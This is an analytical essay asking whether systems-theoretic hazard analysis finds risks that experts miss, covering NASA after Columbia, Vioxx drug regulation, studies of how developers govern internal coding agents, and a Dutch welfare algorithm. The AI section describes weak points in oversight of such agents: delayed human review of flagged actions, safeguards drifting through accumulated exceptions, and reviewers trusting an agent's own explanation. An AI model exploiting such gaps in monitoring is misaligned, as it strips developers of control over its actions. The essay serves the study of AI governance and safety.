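The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts. The accident board concluded that one cause was the safety programme's lack of independence from the shuttle's programme manager. The shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check it. The board recommended a separate technical authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them, much like the one the US Navy uses for submarines. SpaceNews reported that Sean O'Keefe, then NASA's administrator, called this one of the board's most difficult organisational recommendations.

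Under NASA's plan, the chief engineer held the authority and delegated it to "warrant holders", senior specialists who were each responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, or for an engineering discipline. They set technical standards and decided whether to grant a project a waiver, meaning permission to depart from a requirement. They did not report to programme managers, and a central fund paid for their work. Engineers around the agency, called "trusted agents", collected and analysed information for them.

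### How the two groups searched

NASA wanted to know what to include in an early special assessment of the Authority. Its risk experts interviewed stakeholders and held meetings to identify and discuss risks. This was more organised than having one reviewer read a document, but Leveson describes no method for deciding where the experts should look.

The MIT team had a longer procedure, which Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, describe step by step. The team defined the hazard as poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident. From this it derived four broad requirements:

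- Safety comes first in technical decisions.
- Well-qualified experts make those decisions, with broad participation by the staff.
- Safety analyses are available from the early stages of a project until its end.
- Staff can voice technical concerns and get disputes resolved.

The team divided these into 18 more specific requirements, drew the control structure described in NASA's written plan, and looked for whoever was responsible for each one.

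This gap analysis found several omissions. Engineers were supposed to take safety concerns to warrant holders, but there was no channel for complaints about the warrant holders themselves. Nobody was responsible for making sure that engineers and managers learned to use hazard analyses in their decisions. NASA's headquarters safety office would keep some technical standards and hand others to the Authority, but the plan did not clearly specify which. As a result, some standards could go unwritten, or the two bodies could write conflicting ones.

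The first two omissions are easy to trace to the team's list of requirements, which called for appeals channels when part of the safety structure was not working properly and for training in the use of hazard analyses. Once these requirements were written down, anyone could have checked the plan against them, but thinking of them was hard. The team had a lot of knowledge of NASA to draw on. The study reported in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005) ran from September 2004 to February 2005, and Leveson had worked with the agency for much longer.

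For the STPA step, the team adapted the four kinds of unsafe control action to an organisation that makes decisions. The Authority could approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long to decide, or decide well without having any effect. The team considered these possibilities for each responsibility in the control structure, leaving out any that did not apply or did not affect risk. For technical standards, the chief engineer might never create them, create inadequate ones, let outside pressure weaken them, or fail to update them as conditions changed.

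A warrant holder who handled waivers could approve an unsafe one, or approve so many that waivers became routine. Reviews could also take so long that engineers began to work around the warrant holder. This last risk is easy to overlook because a very careful warrant holder seems to improve safety until engineers stop asking for waivers.

### Sorting 250 risks

The team thought most of its 250 risks were important, but NASA could not examine them all in one assessment, so the team divided them into three groups. Immediate concerns belonged in the coming assessment. Longer-term concerns could wait for later assessments, either because the risk would grow with time or because nobody could judge it yet. Routine concerns needed only standard processes such as inspections.

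Support within NASA was an immediate concern because the Authority could not survive without it. Finding good successors to the first warrant holders was a longer-term concern, and would depend partly on how well the first ones did, since talented engineers would not want a job that had gone badly for someone else.

The team also had a computer simulation of the shuttle programme, with variables corresponding to about three-quarters of the risks. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, ran the simulation 200 times, varying the assumptions about the Authority by up to 30% either way. In more than 75% of the runs, the Authority kept risk low for a long time. In the others, it gained credibility quickly and then lost it, and accidents became frequent. These percentages depend on how the team built the simulation,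 so they are not the odds that the real Authority would succeed.

The simulation was more useful for choosing warning signs. In it, the number of incidents under investigation was a better early warning than a buildup of waivers, though the buildup seems an obvious sign of danger. Incidents under investigation rose at the same time as the risk, while waivers built up quickly only once risk was already rising.

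### Is 250 really better than 100?

The MIT team apparently missed nothing that NASA's experts had found. People who interview insiders should learn a few things that outsiders working from a written plan do not know, so if the interviewers learned nothing extra, that is strong evidence for the structured method.

However, Leveson describes the check as an informal review, and she had developed the method herself. Deciding whether two risks match takes judgement. The MIT entry about outside pressure weakening standards could cover several more specific worries, so a stricter judge might have found NASA risks missing from the MIT list. The claim would be much more convincing if an independent judge had compared the lists without knowing which was which.

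The size of the difference is also hard to interpret. Leveson notes that many of the MIT risks were closely related, because people with similar roles fail in similar ways. Suppose NASA's experts wrote one entry about reviewers giving in to schedule pressure, while the MIT team wrote separate entries for the chief engineer and two kinds of warrant holder. The same concern would count once on NASA's list and three times on MIT's. If each concern took two and a half entries on average, 250 entries would cover only 100 concerns.

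Leveson says there were additional risks, which appeared "on the surface" to be as important as NASA's. But she doesn't say whether the missing complaints channel, or any of her other examples, was among them, so NASA's experts may have found the same omissions. A reader therefore can't tell whether the additional risks were serious weaknesses or minor variations.

Part of the difference arises because the MIT team included NASA's administrator, Congress and the White House in the system it analyzed, though Leveson thinks this explains only a small part of the gap. NASA's experts were choosing topics for an internal assessment, so they had little reason to list the failings of Congress. The wider boundary therefore may not show an advantage of the method, even though drawing a control structure naturally leads an analyst to ask who controls the people at the top.

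The narrower goal also makes the totals harder to compare, because experts in a meeting can raise a risk, agree that it is trivial and never write it down. Leveson acknowledges that there is no way to know whether NASA's experts missed the additional risks or discarded them. The MIT team left out some possibilities too, but it counted its 250 risks before sorting them by urgency. It would be fairer to compare NASA's 100 risks with the ones the MIT team selected as immediate concerns, since both lists would then be meant for the same assessment.

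The groups differed in their people as well as their methods. A better test of what STPA contributed would have the same MIT researchers spend the same number of hours criticising the plan without it. Leveson reports similar results from comparisons on spacecraft and missile defence, but those were mainly technical systems.

The MIT researchers treated the matter as settled. In their next NASA project, time and money ran short, so they went back to interviewing experts to identify risks. Dulac and colleagues call this a "more classic (and less complete)" process and say the 2005 study had already proved the structured one. That is a strong conclusion to draw from an informal comparison. They also rightly point out that interviews are useful because many of an organisation's functions are unwritten and some are closely guarded. A control structure drawn from an official plan can easily omit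 these functions.

### What became of the Authority

At least two other groups reviewed NASA's response to the accident. The Return to Flight Task Group checked whether NASA had followed the accident board's recommendations. In a status report published on SpaceRef, it said that NASA had met the intent of the management recommendations and that the Authority was free from the programme's budget and schedule pressures.

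Dulac and colleagues agreed about the warrant holders but not about the trusted agents. These engineers worked on a project and for a warrant holder at the same time, so they still felt pressure from the project's deadlines. An independent warrant holder could therefore make a bad decision based on information from an agent who was not independent. This is probably the clearest case in which the MIT team noticed a problem that a group of experts had overlooked. The team credited the simulation work for the finding, but a careful reader of the plan could have noticed the problem too.

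NASA's auditors were also less satisfied than the Task Group. *NASA's Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2005), by the NASA Office of Inspector General, describes an August review that found "some risks to independence" in the Authority's planned structure. The auditors had by then raised the general concern, and the MIT team had a more specific version of it.

The auditors made no recommendations about the Authority because NASA was already changing it. Under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, the agency began to replace the warrant holders after about a year. Technical authority would move to the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres, under the centre directors. The NASA Office of Inspector General warned that this might not be what the accident board intended. It said the directors would have to avoid the informal chains of command seen before the Columbia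 accident.

The reorganisation made it impossible to find out whether the extra risks mattered. It soon eliminated the warrant holders, so nobody can say how much harm the missing channel for complaints about them would have done. Dulac and colleagues warned that NASA was changing so fast that their models already needed updating.

The MIT team deserves some credit for listing support for the Authority as an immediate concern, since NASA's new leadership soon chose a different arrangement. But most experienced managers would worry about support for a new body that can overrule their colleagues, and NASA's experts may well have listed the same concern.

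Some features of the later system look like responses to the MIT findings, but NASA might have adopted them without the hazard analysis. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the engineers who hold this authority on a project still get their funding from outside it. The accident board had already asked for independence. NASA Ames' *Ames Engineering Technical Authority*, which sets rules for one NASA centre until March 2027, refers to a formal dissent process. After losing two shuttles, NASA probably didn't need a hazard analysis to see the value of dissent. A process for technical disagreements may also be little help to someone whose complaint is about the person in charge.

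### Drug safety after Vioxx

Leveson's book also describes an analysis of a much larger system, which is meant to keep dangerous medicines off the US market. The drug company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because of evidence that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, linked it to more than 27,000 heart attacks or deaths.

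In 2000, a Merck trial found twice as many cardiovascular problems with Vioxx as with an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart. A trial against a placebo could have settled the question, but the FDA never ordered one.

After Vioxx was withdrawn, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, proposed reforms. In 2007 Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which gave the regulator new responsibilities and powers. The researcher Couturier modelled the control structure for drug safety and used the model to examine both the proposals and the Act. Couturier also compared them with recommendations from a separate analysis of the Vioxx case that was based on the same theory of accidents as STPA.

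The gap analysis of the Vioxx case found no obvious gaps, since every safety requirement had at least one party responsible for it. Some had several. The FDA, the drug companies and doctors were all responsible for watching for harmful side effects, an overlap that can help if they share what they know but is otherwise risky. The same technique had revealed missing duties at NASA, whereas the problem with Vioxx was that people had strong reasons to neglect the duties they had.

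Couturier therefore modelled the pressures on each group. A company that has spent heavily on a drug wants to keep selling it, and the more the drug earns, the more a recall would cost. Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, 11% of Merck's revenue. Sales also pay for advertising, which leads to more prescriptions. Reports of side effects should curb prescribing, but doctors had written millions of prescriptions before anyone discovered the first severe side effects.

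The FDA faced pressure both for and against drug recalls. A recall could embarrass the office that approves new drugs, while the office that monitors drugs already on sale had reason to push for one. The industry also had influence, since by 2004 company fees supplied more than half the budget of the FDA's drug centre.

Couturier then added the reforms to the model and judged that most would have their intended effects. A few could backfire, and some necessary changes were missing. The Institute of Medicine and Congress had both concentrated on the FDA and paid too little attention to others who affect drug safety, particularly doctors. The pressures that had weakened the old safeguards would remain and could weaken the new ones. Couturier recommended changes in nearly every part of the system.

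Critics already knew about many of these pressures. Scientists and regulators had complained that the fees encouraged the FDA to treat drug companies as clients, and some people wanted to take drug testing away from manufacturers altogether. The model added a way to consider the pressures together and ask how they would affect a particular reform. This is useful to someone drafting a law, if the model is right.

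Broader recommendations are not necessarily better, though. Congress can change the FDA's powers in a single act, but would find it much harder to change how thousands of doctors respond to advertising. The reformers may have noticed the other pressures and left them out because they thought they could do little about them. As with NASA's shorter list, it is hard to tell whether the omissions were deliberate.

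Hindsight weakens this evidence further. The MIT team at NASA examined a new plan before anyone knew how it would turn out, whereas Couturier started with a known disaster and evidence that had come out in lawsuits, including claims that Merck had hired ghostwriters for journal articles and reported trial results inaccurately. An analyst in 1999 would have had to pick out the pressures that mattered from many possibilities, so the study can't show that a control-structure analysis would have prevented the Vioxx disaster.

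The Institute of Medicine and Congress also had hindsight about Vioxx, so comparing their reforms with Couturier's is fair in that respect. But Couturier had the further advantage of coming after both.

Couturier's prediction that the old pressures would undermine the new law is more valuable because it concerned the future. Testing it would require examining how quickly companies and the FDA acted on warnings about dangerous drugs after 2007, and separating the law's effects from everything else that changed in medicine in those years.

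## Have hazard analyses of AI governance found anything critics had missed?

Hazard analyses of AI governance have probably found a few things that critics missed, but critics had already published most of the findings in a vaguer form. The evidence is weaker than in the NASA case, where two groups examined the same plan at about the same time. The AI governance analyses had no such parallel study, so the best way to judge what they added is to look for each finding in earlier expert work.

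*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is the easiest study to check in this way. In it, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues examined how a developer governs the AI agents that write code for its own staff. They consider control lost when people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. STPA was one of their three methods, but most of their findings about governance came from a related but less familiar method.

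### A method for systems that exist only on paper

Fleming developed Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) in a 2015 thesis at MIT. The method is for the start of a project, when engineers have only a concept of operations, which is a description of how the system should run.

AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic developer from company documents, European law and California's SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risk from their own use of their models and report safety incidents.

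In the first pass, the analysts used only these official documents. They made a table with a row for each control action, showing which controller takes the action, what it acts on and what feedback the controller gets. They marked each entry as stated, implied or absent. The table had 21 rows and 15 controllers, nine of them automated and six of them people or teams.

One complete row describes an automated mechanism that checks each command an agent tries to run, allows those on an approved list and sends the rest to a human. The row for reporting safety incidents to the regulator is incomplete because the documents set out the duty but not who at the company performs it.

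Some practices are so common that nobody would assume a company lacks them just because its plan leaves them out. The analysts assumed the developer follows these practices, rather than counting each omission as a gap, and asked who configures and checks them. This is a sensible way to limit false alarms, but it relies on the analysts' own idea of what is normal.

In the second pass, they checked each requirement from the first pass against other evidence, such as research on monitoring, investigative journalism and whistleblower accounts. They asked whether this evidence supported the requirement, contradicted it or left the matter unknown, and they treat each unknown as something developers should disclose. But they do not report how many requirements fell into each group, so readers can see what the official documents omit but can't tell how often an omission reflects a real failing.

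### Duties without owners

The first pass produced about 50 items. Most of those about monitoring and enforcement concern whether a safeguard has enough capacity. For example, a human may not look at a suspicious case until about 30 minutes after the agent has finished, and an agent can do a lot in that time. Reviewers may also have too little time to check all the code that agents produce.

The official documents describe these technical safeguards in a fair amount of detail. They contain much less about who sets the rules and who coordinates the work. The analysts found four duties with no named owner:

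- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model may reach, including when its access grows
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent

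The documents also don't show who writes the rules for four safeguards they describe: access controls, the list of approved commands, automatic tests of security-relevant code, and sandboxes, which are environments that limit what an agent can do. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so if nobody is responsible for the rules, a series of small exceptions could greatly weaken a safeguard without anyone noticing.

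Finally, the analysts noted that a named officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but they found no named person who can narrow a model's use.

This last finding is less well supported than the others. The analysts' own table gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. Perhaps they meant that the officer can set limits in advance but nobody clearly has the job of pulling back a model that staff already use. That would still be a serious gap, but the paper does not explain the difference.

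### Looking for the same points in earlier work

Carlucci and colleagues concluded that tests of AI models would have revealed none of their findings. They are right, since testing a model can't show who writes the company's access policy. But it is harder to find problems missed by experts who have read the same frameworks.

Two earlier works are particularly useful here. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Many of the criteria include practices that Schuett and colleagues found in 2023 to have broad expert support, so some of the ideas predate the grading. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes ways to govern the models that developers use internally.

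**Access policy.** In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposed a written policy on which employees and AI systems may use an internal model, and on what terms. An oversight board would decide who gets access, audit the permissions regularly and make the final decision on internal deployment. Access would narrow as models became more capable. The point that someone should own the access policy was therefore not new.

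**Authority to pause.** The graders had already complained that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" when they discuss a pause, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The hazard analysts' finding is nearly the same. However, Stelling and colleagues also quote passages that name someone. OpenAI's framework made the company's leadership responsible for all final decisions, and Anthropic's gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Both the graders and the hazard analysts may therefore have overstated the gap.

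**Risk assessments and incident reports.** The graders found that only Microsoft explicitly designated owners for risks, and that most companies seemed to spread responsibility across several roles. They also scored the companies' incident procedures and what each promised to tell governments, but they did not ask who must write the quarterly summary or file an incident report within 15 days. The hazard analysis ties the general complaint about unclear responsibility to particular legal duties, which a regulator can follow up. The gap may not be very serious, since a company can presumably meet a legal deadline without publishing who does the work.

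The graders had noticed both halves of this imbalance between widening and narrowing a model's use, but had not connected them. They gave most companies fairly good marks for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. They also observed that OpenAI promised to halt development at a critical threshold but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. They do quote OpenAI's framework as saying that the board "may reverse a decision", which gives the board a power to narrow use. But a board is unlikely to act within hours, so the company would still need someone who can.

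The board in *AI Behind Closed Doors* would take charge of the access policy. Neither earlier work seems to discuss who writes the list of approved commands, the code tests or the limits of the sandbox.

| Finding | Closest earlier point | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No named owner of the access policy | A board should settle and audit access (*AI Behind Closed Doors*) | April 2025 | Known |
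| No named authority to pause or restrict | Unclear who has the final decision or a veto (Stelling and colleagues) | December 2025 | Known |
| No named owner of catastrophic risk assessments and summaries | Few frameworks designate risk owners (Stelling and colleagues) | December 2025 | Sharpened |
| Nobody named to report incidents to the regulator | Incident procedures vary widely (Stelling and colleagues) | December 2025 | Sharpened |
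| A named power to widen a model's use, but none to narrow it | OpenAI's promise to halt does not cover withdrawal (Stelling and colleagues) | December 2025 | Sharpened |
| No named author of the rules behind four safeguards | A board should take charge of the access policy (*AI Behind Closed Doors*) | April 2025 | Apparently new, except for access |

The table lists dates of first publication. SaferAI's graders revised their text in 2026, so some of their wording may be a few months newer than the date listed.

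The broader conclusion, that outsiders cannot verify how developers govern their internal models, was also familiar. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) had argued in January that governments and the public lack basic information about internal deployment, and that the systems hardest to control are the least accessible to normal oversight.

The one "apparently new" verdict is provisional. An earlier version of the point could well appear in the AI Safety Index, which grades developers on 33 indicators, in METR's comparison of developers' policies, or in the literature on internal audit at AI companies.

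However, this kind of check makes findings look less original than they are. The complaint that companies define risk ownership poorly covers almost any finding that a risk has no owner, much as one broad entry on a list of NASA's risks could cover several narrower ones. Someone who required a closer match might call the incident-reporting gap new.

The two groups were also not fully independent, because Kryś, one of the hazard analysts, works at SaferAI. The analysts may have known about the graders' complaints before they drew their model. If so, STECA deserves less credit for arriving at similar ones.

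### What the graders found and the analysts did not

The hazard analysis also missed weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found. Nine of the 12 developers scored zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Seven scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored zero on commitments to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. None of these weaknesses is among the three patterns that the hazard analysts highlight.

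Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic developer based on several companies' official documents, and gave it an executive-level safety officer because some of those documents describe one. Their analysis therefore missed that most real developers do not describe such an officer. The graders, who scored each company separately, found that only Anthropic documented the position in detail and that the median score for having one was zero.

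The hazard analysts also left out how one company's choices affect others, because they drew the boundary of their analysis around the developer. The graders, who had no such boundary, objected to clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if competitors have weaker ones. They warned that a company that lowers its standards under such a clause also lowers the baseline for the others.

The graders also compared successive versions of the same framework. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review decisions, while version 3.0 referred only to an "appropriate governance function". An analyst who models only the current documents can notice that they name no council, but not that an earlier version named three.

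This doesn't show that grading is the better method, because the graders had a different task and covered four times as many companies. They also worked from a long checklist, so their critique was structured too. They warn that they assessed whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good, and that a company's internal practice may be better or worse than its published policy. Still, their results suggest that anyone with a list of the jobs a well-run company needs to fill can easily find the ownership gaps.

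### Drift, and findings the analysts threw away

The study's third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), goes beyond missing names. It is used to look for problems that can build up through ordinary variation in people's work, even when no safeguard has failed.

At the generic developer, one set of policies governs the programmers, the agents, the code reviews and the monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues describe how the safeguards might weaken together over several months. In their scenario, staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the workload grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and all reduce the margin of safety. Eventually the same mistake could pass through several safeguards that were supposed to back each other up.

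This makes the absence of the people who wrote the rules look more important, since they might notice the exceptions piling up. It also goes further than the graders, who had noticed commitments weakening between published versions. This drift would happen in daily work and might never appear in a published policy.

The other three patterns are simpler. A new model may arrive before staff have adjusted the monitors for it. Code that agents wrote earlier may become the standard for judging what they write later. And a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

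It is unknown whether any of this happens. FRAM is for studying work as people actually do it, but the analysts had only public descriptions of how the work should go. They say they have not confirmed any of the patterns in practice, and that a company may have an owner for every duty on their list without disclosing it. They also accept that other analysts could have built a different model.

They also discarded some FRAM patterns and describe two of them. One was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other was ordinary software quality management. It is good that they reported these, because published hazard analyses rarely mention their false alarms. There is no similar account for STECA.

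The analysts chose not to rank their findings. They argue that estimating severity and likelihood would require operational data that only developers have, and that estimates from public documents would look more precise than they are. This is honest, but it leaves readers to set priorities, which is the hardest part of the job. A drafter can't tell from the list whether a missing incident reporter matters more than a 30-minute delay, or whether either matters.

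### Have developers closed the gaps?

The hazard analysts used version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026. The company has revised it several times since, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, the month after the study appeared.

The newer policy's clearest answer concerns catastrophic risk assessment, because Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer have to judge the company's risk reports. The quarterly summaries for California are a separate obligation.

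According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 removed the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic then clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, but the clarification does not specify who at the company may make that decision.

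In March, Anthropic also published an updated policy on reporting noncompliance, which gives employees more channels and lets them make informal inquiries about possible violations. This makes it easier for a worried engineer to speak up, but it does not settle who must inform the regulator within 15 days.

OpenAI was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, so it is too early to judge that policy by the version the analysts used. Where a gap has closed, there is no evidence that the hazard analysis was the reason. Companies may have been responding to the groups that grade them or to SB 53.

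### Mylius's claim and the missing comparison

Mylius claims more directly that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. To demonstrate this, Mylius started from a published safety case sketch and listed technical, human, organisational and operational causes that the sketch had not made explicit.

However, nobody spent the same number of hours on the same sketch without STPA for comparison, so the evidence doesn't support a claim stronger than "may". Mylius acknowledges that the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Adding causes to it shows that it was incomplete, but not that a careful reader would have missed them.

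The pilot Mylius recommends would come closer to a test, because the company would compare the STPA results with the hazards its current techniques had identified. For a fair comparison, the group using STPA and the group using current techniques would have to work separately and have similar amounts of time.

Other researchers have begun to cite the claim as a finding. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025) presents Mylius's work as showing that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, and adds Leveson's evidence from systems without AI. The field is still small, and Fillingham worked on both this study and the one with Carlucci, so papers that agree may not be independent tests.

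### A welfare algorithm in a Dutch city

The best evidence on what participants contribute to a hazard analysis comes from *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, published in August 2026 by de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. They studied a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses. They concentrated on the entry for Avola, a tool that applies welfare benefit rules and advises caseworkers on who is eligible.

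The study had eight participants: four city employees, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office, which handles citizens' complaints about the city, and two from civil society organisations. Six of them took part in the mapping workshops. After a short introduction to STPA, each received a large printed map of the system and a worksheet with 11 questions. They spent 40 minutes working alone to add to their maps, then another 40 minutes comparing notes. The researchers then merged the six maps and carried out the STPA themselves.

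The city employees added the politicians who commission and approve the tool, while the civil society participants added channels for complaints that were missing from the register, such as the data protection authority and the courts. The civil society participants also asked who had taken part in the city's risk assessments, whether those assessments still applied to the current version of Avola, and what the tool's incident reports contained.

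The ombudsman's staff added the least, and one of them objected to the whole exercise, saying that their work was about the human interest while the map showed the system's point of view. A colleague pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. This is a serious objection to replacing critique with hazard analysis. Someone who handles complaints knows how a refusal affects a family, and the map had no obvious place for that knowledge.

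The STPA gave a plausible account of how an error could persist. A caseworker may trust Avola too much because it seems only to apply the law, and so approve a wrongful refusal. If the citizen complains, the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city may never look at the complaints together. It may therefore not notice that the same error keeps occurring, and the developers would never correct it.

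De Troya and colleagues needed facts from several sources to build this account. City staff explained in interviews how complaints move through the city. A civil society participant had wondered whether the incident reports concerned individual cases or were just technical logs. The city also let the researchers read its assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights, which the register mentions but does not include. The form's answer on how the city measures errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

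This is close to what advocates of hazard analysis promise, since nobody seems to have put these facts together before. It is also more useful than the general worry that people defer to computers, because it shows the city what to change. The city could count the complaints about Avola and send the totals to the developers.

Critics had already reported some of the other findings. For example, the STPA lists the register's lack of a well-defined audience as a hazard, but the researchers note that the Rotterdam Court of Auditors reached the same conclusion about that city's register in 2024.

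The study can't show how much the method contributed. The researchers say participants helped them identify hazards they could not have seen from the register alone. But the participants had years of experience, and the rights assessment was an extra document. Eight knowledgeable people with the same document might have found the same hazards in an ordinary discussion. Dobbe, one of the researchers, has also argued for these methods for years.

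The researchers may already have some of the data for a better comparison. Before the mapping, the ombudsman's staff and the civil society participants brainstormed about the register in a separate workshop, but the paper concentrates on the later stages. Comparing what the same people said before and after they saw the map could give some idea of what the map added, though people also tend to have more ideas the second time they discuss something.

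### Known worries in a formal notation?

Hazard analyses of AI governance have so far mostly restated known worries in a formal notation, as sceptics of the method say. For example, in the STPA part of their study, Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help generate about 250 ways in which a control action could go wrong. These were too specific to be much use, so the researchers grouped them into roughly 30 types. The types include three that are familiar from accident reports: staff who assume that someone else is dealing with a problem, staff who know the safe choice but would be worse off for making it, and staff who have become used to warnings that turned out to be harmless.

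A known worry can still become more useful when an analyst attaches it to a particular duty. A company told that nobody is responsible for incident reports can appoint someone the same day, but it may not know where to begin if told only that it defines risk ownership poorly. An expert with a good checklist can apparently be as precise as a hazard analyst, though. Stelling and colleagues gave a score, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of their 65 criteria at each of the 12 companies, 780 in all.

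The sceptics' charge is less convincing for connections between known facts. The account of how an error in Avola could persist combined the city's handling of complaints with its failure to measure errors. The pattern of drift explained how separate, sensible decisions could weaken several safeguards at once. These two explanations are the strongest cases for added insight in the AI studies, much stronger than a list of missing owners. Both are still hypotheses, because nobody has checked whether the city's complaints conceal a repeated error or whether any developer's safeguards are drifting.

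The formal notation can also do harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether STAMP, the accident theory behind STPA, is as useful for AI as it has been elsewhere. It also warns that an analysis is valid only within the frame it sets, and that more detail within that frame makes people more likely to think a system that passes is safe. A developer could assign every duty that Carlucci and colleagues found unassigned and still have no internal audit and no process for finding unknown risks.

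## How do the methods perform in controlled tests?

Controlled tests of hazard analysis come from engineering and medicine, where researchers can have several teams analyse the same system and compare the results. STPA tends to produce the longest lists of hazards in these tests, but two teams using the same method on the same material can produce very different lists. Few of the tests compare the methods with people working without one, though that comparison matters most for AI governance plans.

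### The Stuttgart experiment

The most direct comparison of the three methods took place at the University of Stuttgart in late 2014. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three groups of seven and gave them design documents for a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, with two hours of training in the method and two hours to apply it. The students had to write safety requirements for the software, such as a rule that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving.

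| Method | Mean recall | Mean share of requirement types found | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.63 | 94 |
| Fault tree | 0.231 | 0.40 | 88 |

Nobody knew how many requirements each system really needed, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner defined "recall" unusually, as the number of requirements each method produced divided by the number all three produced. The three averages add up to exactly 1, which could not happen if two groups had written the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once. Three groups studying the same train doors must surely have agreed on something, so the researchers probably counted duplicates separately. The figure of 0.443 therefore means that the STPA groups wrote about 44% of all the entries. It does not measure what share of the possible problems they found.

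The STPA groups still wrote about a third more than the FMEA groups and nearly twice as much as the fault tree groups. They also took longer. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured efficiency only by the minutes taken, and concluded that STPA was the least efficient method. Measured by output per minute, STPA was about 10% more efficient than FMEA and 45% more efficient than fault trees.

As in the NASA comparison, splitting one concern into several entries raises the count. Counting types of requirement instead, such as missing feedback or wrong output, partly corrects for this, and STPA's lead over FMEA is then much smaller. Even this measure may favour STPA slightly, because the researchers took some of their types from a list of control flaws in Leveson's book.

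The differences in recall are statistically significant. If STPA and FMEA were equally productive, a gap this large would appear in only about 2% of such experiments. But the calculation uses only nine group results, three for each method, and the participants were students, most with no background in safety analysis. Fault trees may have done badly partly because two hours is too short to draw a tree for every unwanted event.

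The main problem for a sceptic is that every group used a formal method. Seven students with the same documents and two hours, but no formal method, might have written as many requirements as the STPA groups, or half as many.

### Does STPA find everything the other methods find?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA has found everything the older methods found, and more. The Stuttgart results can't support a claim that strong, but several engineering studies fit it. In *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues (2014) applied STPA to an uncrewed Japanese spacecraft that carried supplies to the International Space Station. They report that it identified every hazardous scenario in the fault tree analysis used for the craft's design and certification, along with causes the fault trees had left out.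 Another team used STPA on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, and identified 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses.

Leveson's most striking example is the US missile defence system. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, an STPA found so many ways the system could launch an interceptor by accident that the agency in charge delayed deployment and testing for six months. The delay is good evidence that the findings mattered, since an agency would be unlikely to accept it over trivial ones. It is weaker evidence about the method, because the STPA team had the advantage of searching after others had already done so.

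Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that people who had helped to develop STPA carried out most of these comparisons. The 2017 study had a different result. It used a system that warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second researcher then analysed it with FMEA, using the same documents and about the same amount of time, without looking at the STPA results.

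STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA identified 21. Sulaman and colleagues count 13 in common, 9 that only STPA identified and 8 that only FMEA identified. The FMEA hazards included an attacker posing as a sensor to send the system false readings, and the car failing to switch from automatic to manual braking. The hazards that only STPA identified include the car braking unnecessarily because of a false signal.

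The count depends on how finely each researcher divided the hazards. In the table that matches the two lists, two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two narrower FMEA hazards. The 13 shared hazards on the FMEA list therefore count as 11 on the STPA list, so STPA alone identified 11 hazards, not 9. Either way, FMEA identified eight hazards that STPA missed.

Sulaman and colleagues also tested whether STPA is better at finding problems in software. The two methods found almost the same number of software hazards, though STPA gave more detail about the causes, including messages that arrive late. Neither method identified any human errors, perhaps because the driver has little to do in this system.

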